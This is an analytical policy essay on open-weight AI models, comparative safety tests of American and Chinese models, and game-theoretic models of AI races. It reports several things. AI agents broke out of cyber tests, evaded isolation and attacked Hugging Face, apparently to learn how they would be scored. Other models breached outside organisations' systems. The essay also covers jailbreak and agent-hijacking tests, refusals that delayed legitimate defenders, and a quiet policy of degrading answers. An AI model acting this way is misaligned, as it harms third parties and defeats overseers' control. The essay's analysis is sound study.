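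Under the safe harbour, a laboratory could work with its rivals on security threats, including theft and distillation, if it committed to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Independent evaluators would test each model for dangerous abilities, and the laboratory would publish it only if it passed. Cloud companies could then host the weights and compete on price. The laboratory could keep its best model closed if the version it published was good enough to attract users away from Chinese models.

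The labs want protection because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare explains that courts automatically condemn price fixing but weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. Courts would probably treat sharing a list of fraudulent accounts the second way, so it may well be legal, but nobody can be sure beforehand. Just Security reports that company lawyers are therefore reluctant to let researchers contact other labs about security.

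In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. If they are right and the companies can already cooperate legally, the safe harbour may not give the companies enough reason to publish anything.

Even if the protection is valuable, some laboratories might refuse the trade. Anthropic had released no open-weight models when Masnick (2026) published *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. If Anthropic declined, it would have no clear right to cooperate against theft, which could weaken security across the industry. Congress would also have to define a capable model, or a company could meet its obligation by releasing one that nobody wants. Once customers expected a release on a certain date, evaluators would face pressure to approve it.

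### Hedlin's proposal to pay for safer models

Hedlin wants the government to pay for open models rather than require them. His main proposal is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to pay any American developer whose open-weight model meets set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no share in the company. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars, at least a hundred times Lambert's estimate for a single cluster of chips.

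Public money would help open-weight developers cover the cost of training, which is hard to recover because competition among hosts keeps the price of using their models low. Some of these developers report trouble raising capital. Hedlin also proposes that federal agencies favour secure American open models when they need to adapt a model or host it themselves. He suggests that closed laboratories sell distillation rights, so that American open-weight developers could legally train on the closed models' outputs.

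Hedlin's proposal gives developers a stronger reason to work on safety than the Manhattan Institute's trade, under which a model only has to pass. In his plan, the government could pay for safeguards that users can't easily remove. He wants American researchers to develop such methods and share them with China. But his plan costs far more, and the distillation rights could backfire, because Chinese developers could download an open-weight model that had learned from a closed one and get some of the closed model's ability for free.

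Hedlin also expects American open models to help with diplomacy. If both countries publish strong models, a safety agreement would impose similar requirements on each, and China would be less likely to see it as an attack on its industry. Arms negotiators have used a similar argument for building weapons they intend to trade away. But governments can dismantle missiles, and they can't take back model weights that people have already downloaded.

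### A second race

The main objection to all these proposals is that they would start another race to publish the strongest open model. An American release that beat the best Chinese model would give Chinese developers a reason to publish a stronger one, and American developers would then have to respond with another release. Each round would permanently increase the capability of the models that anyone can download.

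Supporters reply that American open models don't have to be at the frontier. Gupta, Fuller and Speer think some models are strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and far enough behind a company's best models to protect its business. They admit that the range of such models is narrow.

One advantage of a model behind the frontier is that people have some experience with its abilities. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* says that the risks of such models are increasingly well understood, whereas a frontier model may bring unfamiliar ones. If a closed model has been in use for eight months, its developer has seen what people try to do with it, and defenders have had time to prepare. But this experience comes from a service with monitoring and safeguards, so it may understate what people would do without them.

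If Chinese open models pass the level of capability that evaluators consider safe, no American open model can be both competitive and safe. This could happen because the level needed to compete rises whenever a Chinese laboratory publishes a better model, but the safe level rises only when defences or safeguards improve. If it did, releasing a dangerous American model would make little difference only if that model were no more useful to attackers than the Chinese one.

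### Evidence for a middle range

The best evidence so far for American open-weight models is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It scored nine points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, a gap equal to nearly eight months of progress at the recent rate. By May 2026 it nevertheless had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as any other model of similar size. OpenAI had also trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that it stayed below its threshold for high risk. However, OpenAI ran that test itself. Chinese models also still produced most open-model tokens on OpenRouter five months later.

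The popularity of small models is also encouraging, because American companies could compete for most downloads with models far too weak to raise the worst risks. They could not win over the users of DeepSeek's largest models that way.

For a convincing demonstration, an American open model well behind the frontier would have to take a substantial share of tokens and derived models from Chinese models and keep that share for more than a few months. Independent evaluators would have to remove the American model's refusals, train it further for harmful tasks, and compare the results with what attackers can already do using public models. They would have to repeat these tests with every generation.

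The White House's voluntary testing framework covers only closed models, according to Tech Brew, perhaps because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open one. But that is a reason to test open models without their safeguards rather than exclude them. NTIA earlier recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights.

Muse Spark 1.2 will be an early test of what companies do voluntarily. During a security evaluation, the closed version 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Tech Policy Press published an argument that Meta should test version 1.2 at least as rigorously before releasing the weights. Thinking Machines has a more cautious policy. According to SmarterX, it starts with monitored access, widens access in stages, and publishes the weights only if the evidence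 supports doing so.

The middle range is probably wider for biological weapons than for hacking. A developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data and still have a model useful for most work. But programming is one of the main things people want from these models, and a model good at finding and fixing flaws in code is usually good at exploiting them too.

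## Whether the developers in the lead are the safer ones

The argument for keeping a lead depends on the developers in front being more careful than those behind them. Developers can be careful in two largely unrelated ways, by making their models hard for outsiders to misuse and by keeping control of the AI systems they run themselves. Keeping the weights private helps a lot against misuse, but it does not by itself stop a company's own AI agents from getting into other organisations' systems without permission, as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did in 2026.

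### Tests of DeepSeek

The most quoted comparison dates from September 2025, when CAISI, part of NIST, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. American reference models complied with 8%.

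CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for its user. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow the planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

One of the four American models was OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, American models complied with 5 to 12% of harmful requests under public jailbreaks. This suggests that much of the gap came from how the companies trained their models, and that a developer can publish a model's weights and still teach it to resist simple jailbreaks. Someone determined to misuse gpt-oss could still retrain it, which CAISI did not test.

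In May 2026, Anthropic repeated the 94% and 8% figures in a passage that goes on to criticise open weights, but it didn't mention that the American models included an open-weight one. By then R1-0528 was a year old. CAISI (2026) measured the ability and cost of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro but reported no tests of its safeguards, so the earlier comparison is weak evidence about DeepSeek's current models.

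The American government also had an interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the DeepSeek evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates". Tests by people outside the government are therefore useful, and there have been several since.

### Tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 had less one-sided results. The testers gave the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. To test hijacking, CAISI used the strongest of 31 public attacks for each scenario, and none of them worked. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American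 ones.

It did worse on biology, where it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored how often models answered and how much detail they gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that gave detailed but useless instructions would therefore look as dangerous as one that gave good ones.

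The safety non-profit SaferAI got a starker result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

These results seem to conflict with CAISI's, probably because the tasks were worded differently. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to build exploits without giving a purpose, the model never refused either. Its refusals therefore protect mainly against people who say they mean harm, which a competent attacker has no reason to do.

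The comparison leaves out the downside of Opus 4.7's refusals. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that in July, refusals by commercial models also delayed Hugging Face's defenders. A test that counts refusals scores a model just as well for refusing the victim as for refusing the attacker. A better test would also count how often the model helps people with a legitimate need.

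British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 together that month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. It completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts, but it was still much weaker than the best American models at building exploits. In tests on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the American models' service safeguards to measure their full ability, so the assessment cannot show how often the public versions would have refused.

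According to Anthropic, an independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did. This is weaker evidence than the government tests because Anthropic competes with Moonshot and quotes no figures from the assessment.

### The model and the service around it

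An open-weight model may have the same kinds of service protections as a closed model when its developer hosts it, but not when a user runs it privately. Comparisons of open and closed models can therefore measure different things, depending on which protections the testers leave on.

| Test | Chinese model | American models | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528, run from its weights | Closed models through a service, and gpt-oss | Protections on DeepSeek's own service |
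| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with no added protections | Public versions, with service safeguards on | Protections on Z.ai's own service; GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed |
| SaferAI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | How often refusals block legitimate work |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, before its weights were public | Versions with service safeguards off | American refusals; biology |

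CAISI's set-up for GLM-5.2 is right for estimating misuse, because an attacker can run the weights themselves. UK AISI found that the safeguards of recent open-weight models barely hindered its tests.

The same set-up is a poor test of how careful Z.ai is. Part of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude comes from training, and part comes from classifiers that Anthropic runs on its service and CAISI did not add to GLM-5.2. Separating the two would require testing both models without classifiers, then testing both companies' services. If the gap between the models without classifiers were small, the American developers' advantage would come mostly from keeping their weights private, and any developer that did the same could have it.

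This matters to the argument for a lead because keeping models closed and making developers careful would then require different policies. A Chinese company could gain most of the protection against misuse by offering its best models only through a hosted service, as Alibaba has done with some of its own.

### What Chinese laboratories publish and do

Evidence about companies can also supplement tests of models. In the count that Anthropic cites, 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. A laboratory can test a model without publishing the results, so the count measures openness about safety work more directly than the work itself, although outsiders can't rely on tests they never see.

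The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar, suggested in the outlet that this might be normal in China because its AI rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

Z.ai behaved differently two months later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company judged GLM-5.3 so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate the model during that time and published its scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that permits almost any use.

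The delay shows that at least one leading Chinese developer will hold back a model because of the danger. But it lasted only two weeks, and the protection then ended for good. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and they can keep that requirement for as long as they like.

### Differences among American companies

American companies have very different safety records. Ma and colleagues (2026) compared American and Chinese models on text and images in *A Safety Report*. Fudan University in Shanghai led the work, so its findings are hard to attribute to American bias. In the standard text tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest average rate of safe responses, at 91.59%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 88.06%. But all the models were highly vulnerable when the researchers tried to break their safeguards, so an average on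 standard tests is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could get.

Closed American models can also be easy to jailbreak. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Next Web points out that a closed developer can fix such a weakness. But keeping the weights private does not make a developer care enough to fix it quickly.

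The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rates companies' practices as well as their models. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta got a D, as did Z.ai and DeepSeek, and Alibaba got a D-. The institute relies heavily on what companies disclose, so its grades partly reward openness. It may also grade strictly, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The order is still informative because the same reviewers graded every company.

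On these grades, the premise that the leaders are more careful fits three companies fairly well and xAI and Meta badly, but policies that slow Chinese developers would protect all five. No company, including the top three, scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems much smarter than today's, which is the question that matters most for very capable AI.

### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the clearest example of a closed developer losing control of its agents. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke out and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

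METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, examined the incident in an August report. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test would be scored. No outsider had stolen or misused a model, and OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done.

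Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations, the earliest in April, during cyber tests that the company had misconfigured. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also altered another company's systems during a security evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work afterwards.

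In each case the safeguards that failed were outside the model. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who thinks safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and the sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the software that turns a chatbot into an agent that can act by itself. None of the comparisons of refusals examines these parts of the system.

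The three incidents do not show that American companies are less careful than Chinese ones. All of them happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack, and a company that never ran such tests would have had no accident of this kind. The companies also disclosed the incidents. A Chinese laboratory could have had similar accidents without anyone outside learning of them, so counting known incidents is a bad way to rank developers.

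Keeping the weights private helped OpenAI stop its agents once it knew about them, because nobody else had a copy to restart. But the leading developers also have the most capable agents, which can do the most damage when they escape, so a leader has to control its agents better than its competitors do just to be equally safe.

A longer lead could make this problem harder to see. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes how companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, partly to test them and partly because a model that speeds up research is more useful to them if rivals don't have it. Regulators and outside testers know little about these models. A model with hidden flaws could pass those flaws on to the next models it helps build.

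Thieves could also take these models. RAND, a research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI developers, from one that stops amateur hackers to one that could withstand the most capable governments. Google said its protections for Gemini 2.5 were in line with the second level. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. AI Frontiers argues that the full fifth level would be too expensive for any one company, and that the strict isolation it requires could slow development. A developer worried about losing first place therefore has a reason to delay these protections.

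### Whether closed laboratories want protection from competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic would gain if governments restricted cheap open-weight models. David Sacks and other critics call this a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules that are supposed to serve the public so that they limit competition instead. The worry, as Axios summarises it, is that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. Some defenders of open weights also fear that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict models whose developers copied nothing.

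Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a different objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, which is that private companies should not decide who may work at the frontier, whatever their motives. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons, and he considers many leaders of the big laboratories thoughtful and serious. He wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with enough computing power for independent scientists to study frontier AI.

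His example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly make its model's answers worse when users seemed to be training a competing system with them. A user who got a worse answer would not have known why. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A company could defend such a measure as protection against distillation, but it also hampers competitors, and outsiders can't tell from the measure alone which purpose mattered more to the company.

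OpenAI responds to the charge of capture by saying it supports openness within a national framework. Its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for a way to evaluate new models quickly. Anthropic says it wants the same mandatory tests for open and closed models, including its own.

Closed AI developers' warnings about open weights are weak evidence of danger because the warnings help their business whether or not they are true. Suppose a closed developer would give such a warning with a probability of 90% if open weights were dangerous and 80% if they weren't. Hearing it would move a listener who put the probability of danger at 50% to only about 53%. If a person with nothing to gain would give the same warning with probabilities of 90% and 10%, hearing it should move that listener from 50% to 90%.

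The laboratory's warning about open weights barely raises the listener's estimate of the risk, but it gives no reason to lower that estimate. The laboratory's motives aren't evidence that open weights are safe, because it would have the same motives if they were dangerous. The sensible response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the laboratory's word.

Such evidence exists for some of the companies' claims. Nobody seriously disputes that a developer can't recall published weights, and the defenders of open weights who signed Microsoft's letter conceded it. British government testers and SaferAI, which does not sell AI models, have both found that leading open-weight models will help with hacking. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos also says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

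Much less independent evidence supports the idea that closed developers can be trusted with their own systems. Most information about their internal safeguards comes from the companies themselves, and the best outside investigation so far followed an attack that OpenAI's safeguards had failed to stop.

The critics' claims need the same checking. Databricks sells services built around open models, and Hugging Face hosts them. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of Databricks, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. Whether he is right depends on how quickly developers in other countries would catch up, not on his business interests.

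We can also check what a proposed rule would prevent and whom it would burden. A ban on powerful open-weight models would remove competitors but would not have helped prevent the break-ins at Hugging Face or at the three organisations Anthropic's models entered. Mandatory inspection of the sandboxes, permissions and monitoring that companies use for their internal agents would most burden the leading closed laboratories, because they run the most capable agents.

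## What models of technology races say about a lead

A careful developer may still drop some precautions when a rival is close behind. People who want a lead for the sake of safety assume that a wide lead removes this pressure. Researchers have examined this assumption with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In most of their models, a wider lead lets the leader take more care. How much more depends on how badly the follower wants to avoid losing, and in some models the most dangerous competitor is a follower that still has some chance of winning.

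### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that it avoids disaster. A winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which would harm every team.

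A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward rivals. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ, its safety s, and the enmity e. The follower can do one of two things:

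- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so this option is worth s × (1 − e).
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worth almost s − Δ, because the follower values its own success at 1.

Overtaking is better if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader would rather win with slightly less safety than lose, so it answers by cutting its own safety a little. The two teams keep cutting until the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/e, where the follower no longer gains by going further. If Δ/e is greater than 1, the leader can take complete precautions. The result is:

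leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4. The follower then gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake.

| Leader's advantage | Safety (chance of disaster) at enmity 1 | Safety (chance of disaster) at enmity 0.5 |
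|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 (80%) | 0.4 (60%) |
| 0.4 | 0.4 (60%) | 0.8 (20%) |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (40%) | 1 (0%) |

This supports both the case for a lead and the critics' worry about hostility, because doubling the lead improves the leader's safety as much as halving the enmity does. If chip controls doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

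Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's affects this calculation, because the leader prefers to win whatever its own enmity is. If the United States leads, the more China fears an American victory, the less cautious the United States can be, and American fear of China makes no difference. An American promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make the race safer if China believed it, and talk of military superiority could make it more dangerous.

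An advantage of 0.2 in the table means that the leader could take a fifth of full precautions and still match a rival that took none. Nobody knows how many months that would be for AI, so we can't use the model to judge whether a six-month lead is small or large.

### More rivals and better information

The nearest rival matters most in this model. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, the average gap between the best team and the second best is the maximum divided by the number of teams plus one. With a maximum of 2, the average gap is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. Since American companies' nearest rivals are usually one another, a longer lead over China would do little for the companies' safety unless they minded losing to one another far less than China minds losing to them.

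Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to a maximum capability of 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The percentages in the table are chances of disaster, and adding teams raises them in every case. But when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters enough, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Merging teams usually reduces the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry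 resources towards speed.

In the model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Cutting safety would then only slightly raise a team's chance of winning, but it would increase the risk in every case where the team would have won anyway. Two teams that know they are almost level will cut nearly all their safety precautions. If real laboratories behave the same way, publishing test scores would make the race more dangerous, because every laboratory could see how close its rivals are.

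In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) found that knowing every team's capability can make a race more dangerous than knowing only one's own if the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. That assumption is extreme. When they let a small lead raise a team's chance of winning only slightly, which is more realistic for research, knowing everyone's capability often made the race safer, because teams that found themselves far apart competed less. People who expect a sudden intelligence explosion therefore have more reason to worry about revealing progress than people who expect steady improvement.

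Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose new capabilities become visible only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, and increases what it gains by breaking an arrangement to slow down. Companies that use their best models internally for months before release create such a delay.

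### Why companies underinvest in safety

Companies can also neglect safety when they have no competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) begins with the usual reasons companies make products safe: customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators set rules. All three work less well for AI. Customers can't easily judge a complex model, and regulators lack good ways to measure its risks. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

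A lead reduces pressure from competitors, but it does not address these problems, because even a company with no rivals would have too little reason to prevent harm to strangers.

Competition adds to the problem when coming first is valuable. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, compare what a company can expect from being careful or careless, given how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. Suppose each company gets 3 points if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 2. Being careful then has the higher expected score only if the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

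Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close, because a company gains more from carelessness when being slightly faster can win first place. If that gain rises from 2 to 2.5 in the example, each company has to be more than 67% sure that the other will be careful before care is its better choice. But a penalty of 1 for carelessness would make care the better choice even in the close race, as long as there is any chance that the other company will be careful. Regulation can therefore do some of what supporters hope a lead will do, and Askell and colleagues think it is one reason why drug companies, which also want to be first, don't race to the bottom on safety.

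Companies can also change the payoffs themselves. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. In the two-team model, this would turn the two rivals into one team. It would work only if OpenAI agreed that the other project was safety-conscious.

### When the follower is the danger

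In *Racing to the Precipice*, the less capable team never wins, so its recklessness matters only because it forces the leader to hurry. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the follower can win, or cause a disaster, at any time. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and the follower can catch up. In each period, a state either waits or deploys what it has, in a more powerful version or a safer one. A state that learns enough can use the technology without risk.

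Whether a gap between the states is safer than a tie depends on how far behind the follower is and how much it minds losing. If it is far behind, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the race becomes riskier if it catches up. If it is close enough to have a real chance and badly wants to avoid losing, it takes the risk of deploying a technology it doesn't yet understand. Stafford and colleagues compare this follower to a runner who is slightly behind and can win only by cutting a corner, but who would have a fair chance of winning honestly if the two were level. The leader may also deploy early, partly to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

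This complicates the case for a longer lead. A six-month lead might make China a capable and frustrated follower, while a 24-month lead might leave it unable to win. If so, extending the lead from six months to 24 would make the race safer, but stopping halfway might not. Letting China catch up could also make the race safer, though almost nobody in Washington proposes it. Stafford and colleagues caution against adjusting the gap based on their model and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never reduces the risk.

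Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the follower in a race acts recklessly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. The unsafe option was faster and offered a way to catch up, so the experiment shows how people react to such incentives, but not whether governments and laboratories face them.

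Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the danger. In one of their examples with low enmity, both states used their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt carried a 16% risk of disaster, but neither used it if the risk was 21%. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This is a problem for Rendall and colleagues, who want the United States to share safety research with its rivals. The problem is smaller when enmity is high, because hostile states may use the dangerous version anyway.

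### Pausing while a rival races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two states would each choose to pause the development of superintelligence out of self-interest. Their preprint comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. In their model, a state that races has a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, and a state that pauses has none. Winning safely is worth 1, and the harm from losing control, C, can be larger than that. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity.

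Each state's decision depends on C and on q, its chance of losing if both states pause. If the winner takes everything and a small lead in capability matters a lot, the model's formulas reduce to two rules. A state joins a rival's pause if C is at least 5.2q − 1. It pauses even while its rival races if C is at least 19.7q − 1.

With no lead, q is 50% for both states. With a lead of 0.2, it is 12% for the leader and 88% for the follower. Applying the two rules gives these outcomes:

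| Cost of losing control (C) | No lead | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Each pauses only if the other does | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Each pauses only if the other does | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the four possible outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust (each does what it expects the other to do), Subversion (only the leader pauses) and Safe Harmony (both pause). A lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but makes the follower less willing to join, because a pause by both would preserve its disadvantage. In the table, the follower joins a pause once C reaches 1.6 if the states are level, but C must reach 3.6 if the follower is behind by 0.2.

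Making victory less valuable also encourages a pause. If the loser kept 30% of the prize, the follower in the table would join the pause at a C of 2.5 instead of racing. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes both states more willing to pause.

In an opinion piece for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha applied the model to Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei asks American companies to slow down while export controls hold China back. Sinha calls the essay a "Subversion document" and objects that a follower stops racing when it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, not when its chip supply falls.

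He is right that a wider lead would not persuade the follower to pause, but it would make the follower less likely to win if it races. If the leader pauses with a lead of 0.2, the follower has a 38% chance of winning under the formulas, and the chance of disaster is 6%. With a lead of 0.4, these fall to 8% and 1%. If both states raced, the chance of disaster would be 15%. This is the strongest support for Amodei's strategy in any of these models, and it doesn't require China to agree to anything.

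The support depends on how little a pause reduces the lead in the model. Pausing while a rival races is equivalent to reducing the lead by 0.15, however long the pause lasts, so a leader that starts 0.2 ahead is still 0.05 ahead. A real pause would reduce the lead further every month.

Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence is American or British, and it shows concern more than willingness to give up an advantage. In their model the follower is harder to persuade, so evidence about how China's leaders see the danger would be more useful.

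### Where AI differs from the models

Most of these models have one winner. *Racing to the Precipice* counts only the winner's precautions, because the race ends when the first team finishes. In practice, several companies have frontier models at the same time, and a company that comes second releases its model too. A careful leader can therefore prevent its own accidents but not those of the companies behind it. When Emery and colleagues counted the losers' precautions as well, the danger generally rose as they gave those precautions more weight, because losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions and each team relies partly on the others to be careful.

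The AI race may also have no finish line, as Anthropic itself says. Askell and colleagues compare AI with research races that never end, in which companies compete only to stay ahead. Even in such a race, a wide lead gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed.

The lead can also change. Armstrong and colleagues treat it as a matter of luck, but laboratories and governments can work to change it, and their efforts may change the rival's enmity. Followers can also copy part of the leader's progress, so the gap grows by less than the leader gains. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that can gradually erase the lead. In that model, a lead is useful because it gives the leader time to respond if the follower breaks an agreement. A lead is therefore valuable even to people who want a treaty, though they would need to know how quickly a determined follower could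 close the gap.

Finally, every precaution in these models slows a team down. In practice, some precautions pay for themselves, because customers want reliable products and accidents are expensive. Suppose the first 0.3 of safety didn't slow a team down. Neither team would gain by dropping it, so with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. The models are therefore most relevant to precautions that customers won't pay for, such as months of extra testing or holding back a finished AI system.

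## What competition has done to testing and release

If close rivals make developers less careful, the effect is likely to show in safety testing, because tests take time and customers rarely see them. Press reports describe OpenAI shortening its tests in 2024 and 2025, and the competitors they name are mostly American. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some training or a release, mostly after accidents or worrying test results. OpenAI, which explained its decisions most fully, did not mention having a comfortable lead.

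### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. Three people described the pressure anonymously, and one complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

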